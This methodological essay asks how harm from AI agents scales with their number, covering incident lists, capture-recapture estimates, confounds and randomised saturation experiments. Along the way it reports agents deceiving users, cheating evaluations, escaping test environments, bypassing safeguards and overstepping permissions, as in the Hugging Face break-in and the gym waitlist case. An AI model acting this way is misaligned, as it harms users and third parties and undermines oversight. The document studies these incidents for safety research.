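Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the rise in incidents with two baselines from X. The number of posts that passed the first screening grew by a factor of 1.7 between the first and last periods, from 31,159 to 53,449. The number of posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction grew by a factor of 1.3, from 151,683 to 192,479. In a regression over all five months, incidents grew by about 47% a month. After allowing for both baselines, they still grew by roughly 27% a month, so more talk about AI on X can't easily explain the whole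 increase.

But neither baseline measures the number of agents. Only about one in 200 screened posts had credible evidence of an incident, so the first baseline mostly measures how much people discuss AI misbehavior. The second includes complaints about AI of any kind. A programmer who goes from running one coding agent to ten may have ten times as many incidents without complaining about AI any more often. Both baselines would then stay flat, just as they would if the programmer had kept one agent that became ten times as dangerous.

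If the number of agents in use grew by a factor of g between the first and last periods, the scaling exponent for reported incidents is

β = ln 4.9 / ln g

| Growth in agents in use (g) | Implied β | Change in incidents per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 3.0 | 2.9 times as many |
| 3 times | 1.4 | 1.6 times as many |
| 4.9 times | 1.0 | No change |
| 10 times | 0.7 | Half as many |

The same data can therefore support the conclusion that harm grows more slowly than the number of agents or that it grows much faster. Chance variation affects β less than the choice of g does. Allowing for the extra variation the researchers found in daily counts, the true increase was probably between 3.4 and 7 times, which puts β between about 1.1 and 1.8 if g is 3.

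Changes in reporting add another unknown. If an incident became r times as likely to end up on the list, the formula becomes

β = ln(4.9/r) / ln g

With g at 3 and r at 1.7, β falls from 1.4 to about 1.0. If reporting grew only as much as the number of screened posts, that would be enough to make proportional growth look like acceleration.

The available figures on use don't narrow this down much. IDC's forecast of a fortyfold increase in agents between 2025 and 2029 would mean growth of about 36% in four months if it were steady, and a β of about 5, which is hard to believe. IDC's average probably doesn't reflect the growth of the agents that people complain about on X. Many of the incidents involved coding assistants or OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents that came out in November 2025. Few people, if any, could have been using OpenClaw in the first month of the study,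 so its use must have grown enormously. McKinsey's survey doesn't help either, because it counts companies that are scaling up agents, not the agents they run.

Harm grew in proportion to use only if the number of agents rose by nearly 50% a month. Popular new software can grow that fast, but showing that these agents did would require usage data. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't count the occasions when a model could have schemed but didn't, which would be the equivalent of Waymo's mileage. They list wider use, changes in reporting and changes in the models as possible causes of the increase. The models also became more capable over those months.

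The denominator also has to count the kinds of systems involved in the incidents. Some of the 698 incidents involved chatbots, and dividing those by the number of coding agents would make no sense. In one, xAI's Grok told a user for months about review queues and support tickets that didn't exist.

### A fall before the record

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience now runs an ongoing version of this search, the Loss of Control Observatory, funded by AISI. The observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, bringing the total to 1,664 by 9 August, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026).

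The rise in incidents in July was a return to an earlier level. The daily average went from 5.3 in June to 9.9 in July, a near doubling that headlines focused on, but it had been 10.0 in the last month of the original study. The Observatory's previous peak was 10.5 a day in March, and the average for the 30 days to 7 August was 11.3, a record by only 8%. If incidents had kept growing at the study's rate of 47% a month, there would have been about 40 a day by June.

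The number of agents in use probably didn't halve between March and June, and it may well have grown. If it grew, β was negative over those months. If it then grew by 20% between June and July, β for that month was about 3.6. A power law's exponent doesn't change sign, so something besides the number of agents must have had a large effect on the count, possibly people's willingness to post, the behavior of new models or the Observatory's search methods. A researcher with only the data up to March, or only the data from June onwards, would have seen steep growth and might have attributed it to the number of agents.

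### Publicity in July

The July increase coincided with a lot of news about agents. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July the break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* reports that Anthropic then revealed that its own system had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, and that Meta said one of its agents had exploited a flaw in another company's service. A user who had ignored an agent's odd behavior in June had more reason to post about it in late July. Drug regulators, who also depend on voluntary reports, call this stimulated reporting.

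By a rough calculation from the published totals, publicity alone could explain the increase only if it multiplied reporting by 2.7. This assumes that agents misbehaved as often in July as in June and that reporting changed only on 16 July. The first 15 days of July would then have had about 79 incidents, leaving 227 for the last 16 days, or about 14 a day.

The count for the 30 days to 7 August overlaps with the July total from 9 to 31 July. Subtracting one from the other shows that the first week of August had 32 more incidents than the first eight days of July. If those eight days were still at June's rate, they had about 42 incidents and the first week of August had about 74, or 10.6 a day. If the increase began on 16 July, reporting would have jumped to 14 a day and then begun to fall, as one would expect when a news story fades. But the totals are equally consistent with a real increase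 that began a week earlier.

Some evidence suggests that publicity does not fully explain the rise in reported incidents. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reports that a growing proportion of incidents showed more severe deception. Publicity should mainly add minor cases that people would otherwise have ignored, which would lower that proportion. But stories about deceptive agents may also have taught users to recognise deception, which would raise it.

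Daily counts would help show whether publicity caused the increase, because news on 16 July can't have caused an increase on 10 July. The baselines from the original study would also help, because they follow discussion. That makes them poor measures of the number of agents but useful for detecting a burst of publicity. Publicity would be a likely cause if screened posts also doubled in late July, and a less likely one if they barely moved.

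### Other lists and what they count

Most older incident lists depend on the news. Editors of the AI Incident Database, which covers AI of every kind, add cases drawn largely from news reports. Atherton (2026) counted 109 additions from February to April 2026 in *AI Incident Roundup*, and 148 from May to July in the following roundup. This 36% increase doesn't show that 36% more incidents occurred, because the editors sometimes add an incident long after it happened.

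The database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed incidents up to number 1697 by 21 September, so the editors were adding about 1.5 incidents a day after July, compared with 1.6 a day in the three months before. The surge on X didn't speed them up, perhaps because few of those incidents made the news or because the editors were already adding cases as fast as they could. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database had only a small fraction of the incidents they found on X. Many of its entries have nothing to do with agents. For example, incident 1697 is about a police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing.

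The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically identifies incidents from news articles. In late September it had about 17,991 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Both rely on the news, so the totals evidently depend a great deal on what each chooses to include. One OECD entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), is a news story about the Observatory's July figures, so more than 300 incidents on the Observatory's list became a single incident on the OECD's. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This again compares incidents with the amount of discussion about AI, so it can't show whether agents have become safer.

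METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a much shorter list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. METR took 18 from its own evaluations and 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. It chose the 18 as the most interesting from a larger number of cheating attempts, more than 100 of which had succeeded. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, and three from OpenAI. A company that publishes more detail will fill more of the list, so Anthropic's agents may not misbehave more than its rivals' do. METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

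This kind of list still helps in judging severity. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overstepping limits and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. But if METR listed 88 cases next year, nobody could infer that agents had become twice as harmful or twice as numerous.

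The largest count comes from the AI companies. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing safeguards, escaping from test environments or hijacking websites. The episodes came from internal tests and real use, and included failed attempts. Most were not known to have caused harm.

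Part of the explanation is the amount of testing. According to Mills, companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. A model that misbehaves in 2% of a million runs produces 20,000 episodes. Some tests are also designed to provoke misbehavior. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5% of runs of one kind, but these were adversarial experiments in which escaping was the only way to complete the task, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. Anthropic can calculate that rate because it knows how many runs there were. The lists based on posts and news lack such a total.

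Marcus (2026) wrote in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* that OpenAI had spoken of "dozens" of incidents only days earlier. The publicly known total therefore rose by a factor of several hundred or more before the number of agents could have changed noticeably. Nearly all of the increase must have come from people looking harder and disclosing more.

| List | Where its entries come from | Size in 2026 | What one entry is |
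|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Control Observatory | Posts on X | 1,664 by August | An event in real use, after merging duplicates |
| AI Incident Database | Mostly news reports | 1,697 by September | An event involving any kind of AI |
| OECD monitor | News articles | About 17,991 by September | An event or hazard, or a story about many events |
| *Documented AI Agent Incidents* | Company documents and METR's tests | 44 | A hand-picked case of deliberate misbehavior |
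| Company reviews reported by Mills | Test runs and real use | Tens of thousands | An episode of misbehavior, harmful or not |

The Observatory and the AI Incident Database are almost the same size, but they have few incidents in common.

### One incident with hundreds of agents

The Hugging Face break-in shows why the choice of unit matters for β. Mills reports that hundreds of agents took part, and The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) puts the number at around 700. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the break-in the most severe incident the company had seen. In a list of incidents it would be one entry, and so would a case from the News International article in which an OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to get its user into a morning class.

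*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes another case, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's took over a German message board during a web-search task and wrote 18,000 posts. This could reasonably count as one incident, as 18,000, or as one for each agent that posted.

If agents misbehave in larger groups as they become more numerous, a count of incidents will understate the growth. Suppose the number of misbehaving agents grows as N^β, where N is the number running at once, and the average size of a misbehaving group grows as N^γ. The number of incidents is the first divided by the second, so

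number of incidents ∝ N^(β − γ)

Suppose 1% of agents misbehave however many there are (β = 1), they act in groups whose size grows with the square root of N (γ = 0.5), and each group causes one incident. With 10,000 agents, 100 misbehave, and if they act in groups of 10 there are 10 incidents. With a million agents, 10,000 misbehave in groups of 100, so there are 100 incidents, only ten times as many for a hundred times the agents. An analyst with only the incident count would report an exponent of 0.5 and conclude that agents were getting safer, even though the same share of them misbehaved and did so in larger groups.

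This would be an especially bad mistake for anyone testing the view that interactions make harm grow faster, because that view predicts coordination. Recording the number of agents in each incident would avoid it. For the break-in, OpenAI could reconstruct that number from its own logs. An outside observer usually can't, and someone who posts a screenshot on X is likely to see only one agent.

### Estimating the incidents that no list contains

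Ecologists often estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch roughly equals the share of all the lake's fish that were caught the first time. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of incidents.

Suppose one list has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 30 are on both. The first list caught 30 of the 150 incidents on the second, or 20%. If it caught 20% of all incidents, the total is 200 divided by 0.2, or 1,000. In general,

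estimated total = n₁·n₂/m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the lists and m is the number of incidents they share. The two lists contain 320 different incidents between them, so about 680 are on neither. Chance alone gives the total a 95% interval of roughly 700 to 1,260.

The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. This assumption often fails because some incidents are easier to notice than others. Suppose 100 incidents are newsworthy and each list includes half of them, with 25 in common. Another 3,000 are obscure, and the first list includes 150 of these and the second 100, with 5 in common. The lists again have 200 and 150 incidents and share 30, so the formula still gives 1,000, but the true total is 3,100.

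Lists that cover different kinds of incident cause the opposite error, an overestimate. An episode inside a company's test environment will almost never appear in a user's post on X. If the overlap fell from 30 to 3 for this reason, the estimate would rise to 10,000. An analyst who failed to recognise half of the 30 shared incidents would also raise the estimate, from 1,000 to 2,000. Matching would be hard when one list records a news story and another records the events behind it.

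Most of the existing lists aren't independent enough. The tracker in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. All of its incidents come from that database, so comparing the two would suggest that the database had missed nothing. METR's list has the same problem with Anthropic's system cards. The OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database are both more likely to include newsworthy events, so comparing them would probably underestimate the total. The Observatory and the AI Incident Database would be a better pair, although journalists find some stories on X.

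Capture-recapture could also help with the reporting problem by showing whether a list includes a larger share of incidents than before. Suppose a second, independent list had 40 real-world incidents in each of June and July. If the Observatory had recorded 4 of the 40 from June, its 158 incidents would imply a total of about 1,580. If it had recorded 8 of the 40 from July, its 306 would imply a total of about 1,530. Better detection would then explain the entire apparent doubling.

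With overlaps this small, however, the ratio between the two months would be uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction. A second list ten times as long would reduce that factor to about 1.4. The companies' own records of real use are the most likely source of a list that long, and The News International reports that the Observatory has asked AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents. The companies would have to search their logs systematically, because if they mainly investigated cases that users had already complained about on X, the two lists would overlap too much and the estimated total would be too low.

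## How to separate the number of agents from everything else that changes with it

Even a complete list of incidents, matched with the number of agents running each month, could give the wrong exponent β. While the number of agents grows, developers release more capable models, users hand over riskier tasks and companies add safeguards, and any of these changes can distort the estimate.

### How a time trend misleads

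Suppose the number of agents running at once doubles every six months. Over the same six months, each agent becomes 30% more harmful because users give it broader permissions, and the agents never affect one another. Harm then grows by a factor of 2.6 every six months, and anyone who fits the power law to these data gets

β = ln 2.6 / ln 2 = 1 + ln 1.3 / ln 2 ≈ 1.38

The true exponent is 1, and the other 0.38 comes entirely from the broader permissions. Several more years of the same data would only make the analyst more confident of the wrong answer. In general,

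estimated β = true β + ln r / ln g

where g is the factor by which the number of agents grows in a period, and r is the factor by which harm per agent changes in that period for unrelated reasons. Slower growth in numbers makes the error worse. If the number of agents doubled only once a year while permissions broadened at the same pace, the estimate would be 1.76.

Better safeguards can hide acceleration in the same way. If the true β is 1.3 and new safeguards cut harm per agent by 19% every six months, the estimated β is almost exactly 1. An analyst would correctly report that past harm grew in proportion to the number of agents. But if the safeguards then stopped improving, each doubling of agents would multiply harm by about 2.5 instead of 2.

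Adding the date to the regression often fails to isolate the effect of the number of agents. If that number doubles exactly every six months, its logarithm rises in a straight line over time, and no amount of data can separate its effect from the effect of the date. Only months when growth departed from its trend help to separate them. If the date accounts for 95% of the variation in log N, the standard error of β is about 4.5 times what it would be if log N and the date were unrelated.

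However, analysts shouldn't control for every change that accompanies growth in the number of agents. If banks tighten their checks because they see so many agents, the resulting reduction in harm is an effect of the number of agents. Jacobsen explains safety in numbers similarly, with drivers slowing down when they see more people walking and cycling. If banks tighten their checks because of an unrelated law, the tightening is a confound. β could be below 1 when reactions to the number of agents are included and above 1 when they are excluded, so a study has to specify which it estimates.

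### When incidents change the number of agents

Harm can also affect the number of agents. Suppose 100 companies each run 1,000 agents and expect 10 incidents a year. By luck, half the companies have 13 incidents and half have 7. The unlucky companies then cut their fleets to 700 agents, and the lucky ones expand to 1,300. An analyst who compares the year's incidents with the year-end number of agents will estimate a scaling exponent of ln(13/7) / ln(700/1,300), or −1, as if adding agents prevented incidents.

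Comparing the new fleet sizes with the following year's incidents would give the correct β of 1, because the differences in the first year were luck. If some companies are persistently careless and cut their fleets for that reason, the small fleets will have more incidents per agent in later years too, and β will still be too low. Reverse causation can also push β up, for example when companies respond to fraud by installing more security agents.

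### What researchers can learn without an experiment

Following one unchanged model version as its use grows removes the effect of newer models. But it isolates the number of agents only if later users resemble earlier ones, give the model similar tasks and instructions, and connect it to similar tools. Differences in instructions can matter a great deal. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of one GPT model chose repeatedly between two roads that slow down as more drivers use them. A daily message recommended the road that had been less crowded the day before. With the same model and number of agents, adding one sentence warning that other drivers might follow the same advice led nearly all the agents to stay on the crowded road and raised the average journey from 64 to 95 minutes.

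Comparing several platforms over time can remove changes that affect all of them. The usual regression is

log H = platform effect + month effect + β·log N

The platform effect absorbs lasting differences, such as one platform's careless users. The month effect absorbs anything that changes harm by the same proportion on every platform, such as a new model that they all adopt. For example, suppose harm per agent rises 30% everywhere. Platform A goes from 1,000 agents to 4,000, and its incidents go from 10 to 52. Platform B goes from 1,000 agents to 2,000, and its incidents go from 10 to 26. Estimated separately, β is 1.19 for A and 1.38 for B. But A ends with twice as many agents and twice as many incidents as B, so comparing them gives a β of 1.

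This method fails if the platforms that grow fastest also change in other ways, perhaps by allowing agents to make payments. It also misses harm that agents do across platforms. If agents on all the platforms together overload a shared service, the month effect will absorb the damage, and β will be too low.

Staggered rollouts allow a similar comparison between places that already have an agent and places still waiting for it. The order has to be unrelated to how harm would have changed without the agent, which is doubtful if companies launch first where rules are loose. An ordinary fixed-effects regression may use the early places as a baseline for the late ones. If harm in the early places is still rising as their agents begin to interact, the regression will subtract that rise and understate the harm. Using only places still waiting as the baseline avoids this. A rollout that takes every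 place from no agents to 1,000 can show how much harm 1,000 agents do, but estimating β requires rollouts of different sizes.

When a system is rolled out everywhere at once, researchers can sometimes compare places that were more exposed to it with places that were less exposed. In 2019 China's largest platform for resale housing gave its human estate agents an AI copilot that suggested properties, replies and price changes. The copilot worked only in the chat function of the company's app, so Cong, Hui and Zhou (2025), in *AI Copilots in Real Estate*, compared districts where many sales had already gone through the app with districts where few had. The comparison covered 18 cities and used fixed effects for each neighbourhood and for each city in each month. In one city, Jinan, the copilot was also unavailable for about 11 months in a randomly chosen half of the neighbourhoods. Using both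 designs, they concluded that the copilot made homes sell faster and at higher prices. The copilot only advised people, so the study provides little evidence about autonomous agents, but a platform could use both designs to study them.

A sudden pause can cut the number of agents within hours, before models or tasks have time to change. An accidental outage is better than a safety ban, because a ban usually follows an unusually bad period. Suppose a platform averages 10 incidents a month, and its owner responds to a month with 16 by switching off half the agents. If harm is proportional to the number of agents, the next month will have about 5 incidents. Comparing 5 with 16 gives a β of about 1.7, but comparing it with the long-run average of 10 gives the correct value of 1. Bans may also remove the riskiest agents first, or push users towards other agents that the analyst doesn't count.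 If harm has hysteresis, so that it falls along a different path from the one it rose along, a pause won't show how it grew.

Short pauses also contain few incidents. With a β of 1.15, halving the number of agents would cut incidents from 100 to about 45, compared with 50 under proportional growth. The standard error of β would be about 0.26, too large to distinguish the two using a single pause of this kind. Distinguishing them would require more than 1,000 incidents before the pause, and a pause as long as the period in which those incidents were counted.

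### Randomising the share of agents in each community

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by choosing the number of agents at random. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) analyses the randomised saturation design, which randomises in two stages. The experimenter first assigns each community or market a saturation, the share of its members who will receive the treatment, and then chooses which members receive it. Hudgens and Halloran showed in 2008 that such a design can measure effects on treated and untreated people separately, provided that people in one community don't affect those in another.

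If p is the saturation, the average effect on the whole community is

total effect = p·(effect on treated members) + (1 − p)·(effect on untreated members)

Both effects are relative to communities where nobody receives the treatment, and both can change with p.

Experimenters can skip the first stage when groups are small. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) shows that researchers can identify spillovers as long as every possible assignment has some chance of occurring. If each member of a group of four has a 50% chance of getting an agent, the groups will range from no agents to four. But in a community of 1,000, the share with agents would almost always be between 47% and 53%, so an experimenter who wants to compare 25% with 75% has to set those shares deliberately.

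The best-known example is *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012), which evaluated a French programme in which private agencies gave unemployed young graduates intensive help with finding work. In each of 235 local job markets, the researchers randomly set the share of eligible job seekers to be offered help at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, then randomly chose who would get the offer. Surveyors reached 21,431 people eight months later, and the main analysis covers the 11,806 who did not report having a job at the start.

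Job seekers who were offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those in the same areas who were not. But those not offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than job seekers in areas with no programme, though this difference was significant only at the 10% level. Compared with areas that had no programme, an offer of help raised the chance of a stable job by only about 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the same estimates applied in an area where half of the eligible job seekers were offered help, average employment among them would fall by about 0.85 points. Comparing people only within areas would have shown a benefit of 2.5 points and missed the displacement of job seekers who were not offered help. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised evaluations, the displacement reached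 7.7 points in the most competitive job markets, and the gains among people offered help disappeared within a year.

Crépon and colleagues couldn't tell whether displacement grew with saturation, the share of eligible graduates offered help. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers, so increasing saturation from 25% to 75% raised the share of young job seekers with offers by 9.5 points. Only about 35% of people with offers enrolled, so the share who got help rose by about 3 points. Similarly, giving agents to 75% of one company's customers might barely change the share of agents in the market where they trade.

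### A saturation experiment for agents

Suppose researchers recruit communities of 1,000 users and assign each community a saturation of 0, 25, 50 or 75%. Each chosen user gets one agent, and all the agents run at once. The researchers count incidents that affect any member, with or without an agent, and subtract the average number in communities with no agents. The table shows the expected harm per agent if the first 250 agents cause 2.5 incidents a month. In the last column, each agent beyond a threshold of 400 adds 0.05 incidents a month instead of 0.01.

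| Saturation | Agents running | Proportional (β = 1) | Superlinear (β = 1.2) | Threshold at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | – | – | – |
| 25% | 250 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 500 | 10 | 11.5 | 18 |
| 75% | 750 | 10 | 12.5 | 28.7 |

*Incidents a month per 1,000 agents, after subtracting incidents that would happen without agents*

The researchers need the communities with no agents so they can subtract background incidents. If they didn't subtract a background of 5 incidents a month in each community, harm proportional to the number of agents would appear to fall from 30 incidents per 1,000 agents at 25% saturation to about 17 at 75%. Baird and colleagues point out that testing whether the effect on each group of users curves upward or downward takes at least three saturations between 0 and 100%.

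These communities are all the same size, so the number of agents and their share rise together. To separate the two, the researchers could add communities of 500 users at 50% saturation, which would have 250 agents, as many as the 1,000-user communities have at 25%. If harm per agent were the same in both, the number of agents would probably matter rather than their share. If it were higher in the smaller communities, the share would matter too, perhaps because people there had fewer other people to deal with.

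### Experiments that varied the share of agents

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly varied the share of AI agents on a live platform and measured the harm. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Ju and Aral randomly assigned 2,310 people to teams with another person or with an AI, which varies whether a team includes an AI but not the share of AI agents in a market. In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents bought and sold real goods for 69 employees. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic ran a pilot called Project Deal where AI agents represented employees* (2026), Anthropic ran four versions of the market to compare models, and people with more advanced models got better deals.

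Some online experiments varied the share of agents. Ezaki and colleagues ran their road game with groups of 20 drivers, of whom 5, 10 or 15 were GPT agents and the rest were people. Everyone got the recommendation and the warning. The last column of the table shows the group's extra travel time relative to all-human groups, divided by the number of agents.

| Agents among 20 drivers | Average journey (minutes) | People's journeys | Agents' journeys | Extra minutes per agent |
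|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 | 61.8 | – | – |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 | −2 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 0 |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 12 |
| 20 | 96 | – | 96 | 34 |

Agents did almost no collective harm until they made up more than half of the group. The agents crowded onto one road, and people increasingly took the other, which kept traffic balanced as long as there were enough of them. Five people can't balance 15 agents on one road. This clearly explains the threshold, but the mechanism depends on the share of agents, since every group had 20 drivers. It also depends on the model. In all-agent groups, the same warning made Claude and Gemini agents avoid the recommended road more, but they didn't lock onto one road as the GPT agents did.

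*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of adding agents changed direction as their share of the group rose. People and agents in mixed groups repeatedly described an abstract shape to random partners, and the researchers measured how similar the group's descriptions became. Compared with all-human groups, similarity was 8% higher when agents made up 12.5% of the group, 23% lower at 33.3%, and 15% lower at 50%. At 75% it was about 4% higher, but the group had adopted the agents' way of describing the shape. An experiment that tested only 0% and 75% would have missed the drop in similarity between them. The samples were very small, with only three agents in the 12.5% condition.

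Chen and colleagues' results also show how easily the effect of changing the model could be mistaken for the effect of adding agents. When they switched the agents to a weaker model, with agents at a 33.3% share, similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73, slightly above the 0.70 of the all-human groups. If a platform upgraded from the weaker model to the stronger one while its share of agents was growing, an analyst could blame the growth for a breakdown that the upgrade caused.

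People may also react to how many agents they think are present. In Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri's *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), groups of three people bargained over money, and the experimenters falsely presented some of them to the others as AI. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less, and the gap was nearly twice as large when one player had the label as when two did. A saturation experiment that tells users the share of agents therefore measures their reaction to that information as well as what the agents do. In the road game, people knew that some drivers were AI but not how many, and their average guess of the AI share stayed between 63% and 69% while the true share ranged from 25% to 75%.

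### Few communities, rare disasters and consent

The number of independent communities limits what a saturation experiment can detect. Suppose the experiment lasts a year, communities typically differ in harm by a factor of 1.6 for reasons unrelated to agents, and subtracting background incidents adds no noise. About five communities at 25% saturation and five at 75% would usually be enough to distinguish the threshold curve in the earlier table from proportional growth. Distinguishing a β of 1.2 from proportional growth would take nearly 90 communities at each level.

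Testing several saturations also makes the simplest comparison, the overall effect of treatment, less precise. In an example with 100 communities of 10 people, Baird and colleagues calculate that the standard error of this effect is 0.113 with the five saturations of the French study, compared with 0.097 with a single saturation of 50% and an untreated group. The five-saturation design would need about a third more communities to be as precise.

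Ezaki and colleagues studied 24 mixed groups in eight blocks, and in every block congestion became more uneven as the share of agents rose. If the blocks are independent, the probability of such a result by chance is 1 in 256. But some blocks shared recruitment periods, so they may not be independent. If those blocks are combined, the lowest probability the test could have given is 1 in 16 or 1 in 4, depending on which ones are counted as one.

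Markets of agents may differ even more from one another. In the simulated freight markets of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), 50 language-model agents chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. Business became much more concentrated in a few carriers in some markets than in others, mostly because the simulation had set up the markets with random differences. With only three or four real markets, researchers could easily mistake such differences for an effect of saturation.

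*Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets* (2025) offers an alternative for a platform with only one market. It estimates each participant's effect on everyone else and adds this to the participant's own outcome. This lets researchers predict the effect of treating a slightly larger share of participants without changing that share. But the method applies to small changes in centralised markets, so it couldn't reveal a threshold far above the current number of agents.

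Communities may also affect one another. If agents in a high-saturation community send fraudulent messages to people everywhere, harm rises in the comparison communities too, and the experiment underestimates the effect. In the Chinese housing study, company rules limited this spillover by keeping estate agents within their local areas. AI agents on the open internet have no such boundaries. Researchers could at least check whether communities with no agents but close ties to high-saturation ones have more incidents than other communities with no agents.

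Severe harms are usually too rare to measure in an experiment of feasible size. Ten communities at each of the four saturations would have 15,000 agents in total. If a severe incident happens once in every 100,000 months of agent activity, a year-long experiment would produce about two on average. Researchers could count near misses instead, but they would have to assume that the same share of near misses turns into severe incidents at every saturation. If cascades grow with the number of agents, that share would rise, and counting near misses would understate the acceleration in severe harm.

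The design also exposes people who never agreed to use an agent, because it measures harm to them too. Randomly delaying a company's planned rollout is easier to justify, since nobody encounters more agents than they would have anyway. Researchers can also start with low saturations and raise them in steps. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) suggests extending the two-stage design to repeated rounds, mainly to observe how spillovers develop over time.

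Raising saturation in steps requires a rule for when to stop, and a poorly chosen rule would bring back reverse causation. If each community moved to a higher saturation only after a month with few incidents, the safest communities would end up with the most agents, and harm would seem to grow more slowly than it does. Applying the rule to the total incidents across all communities at the same saturation would avoid this.
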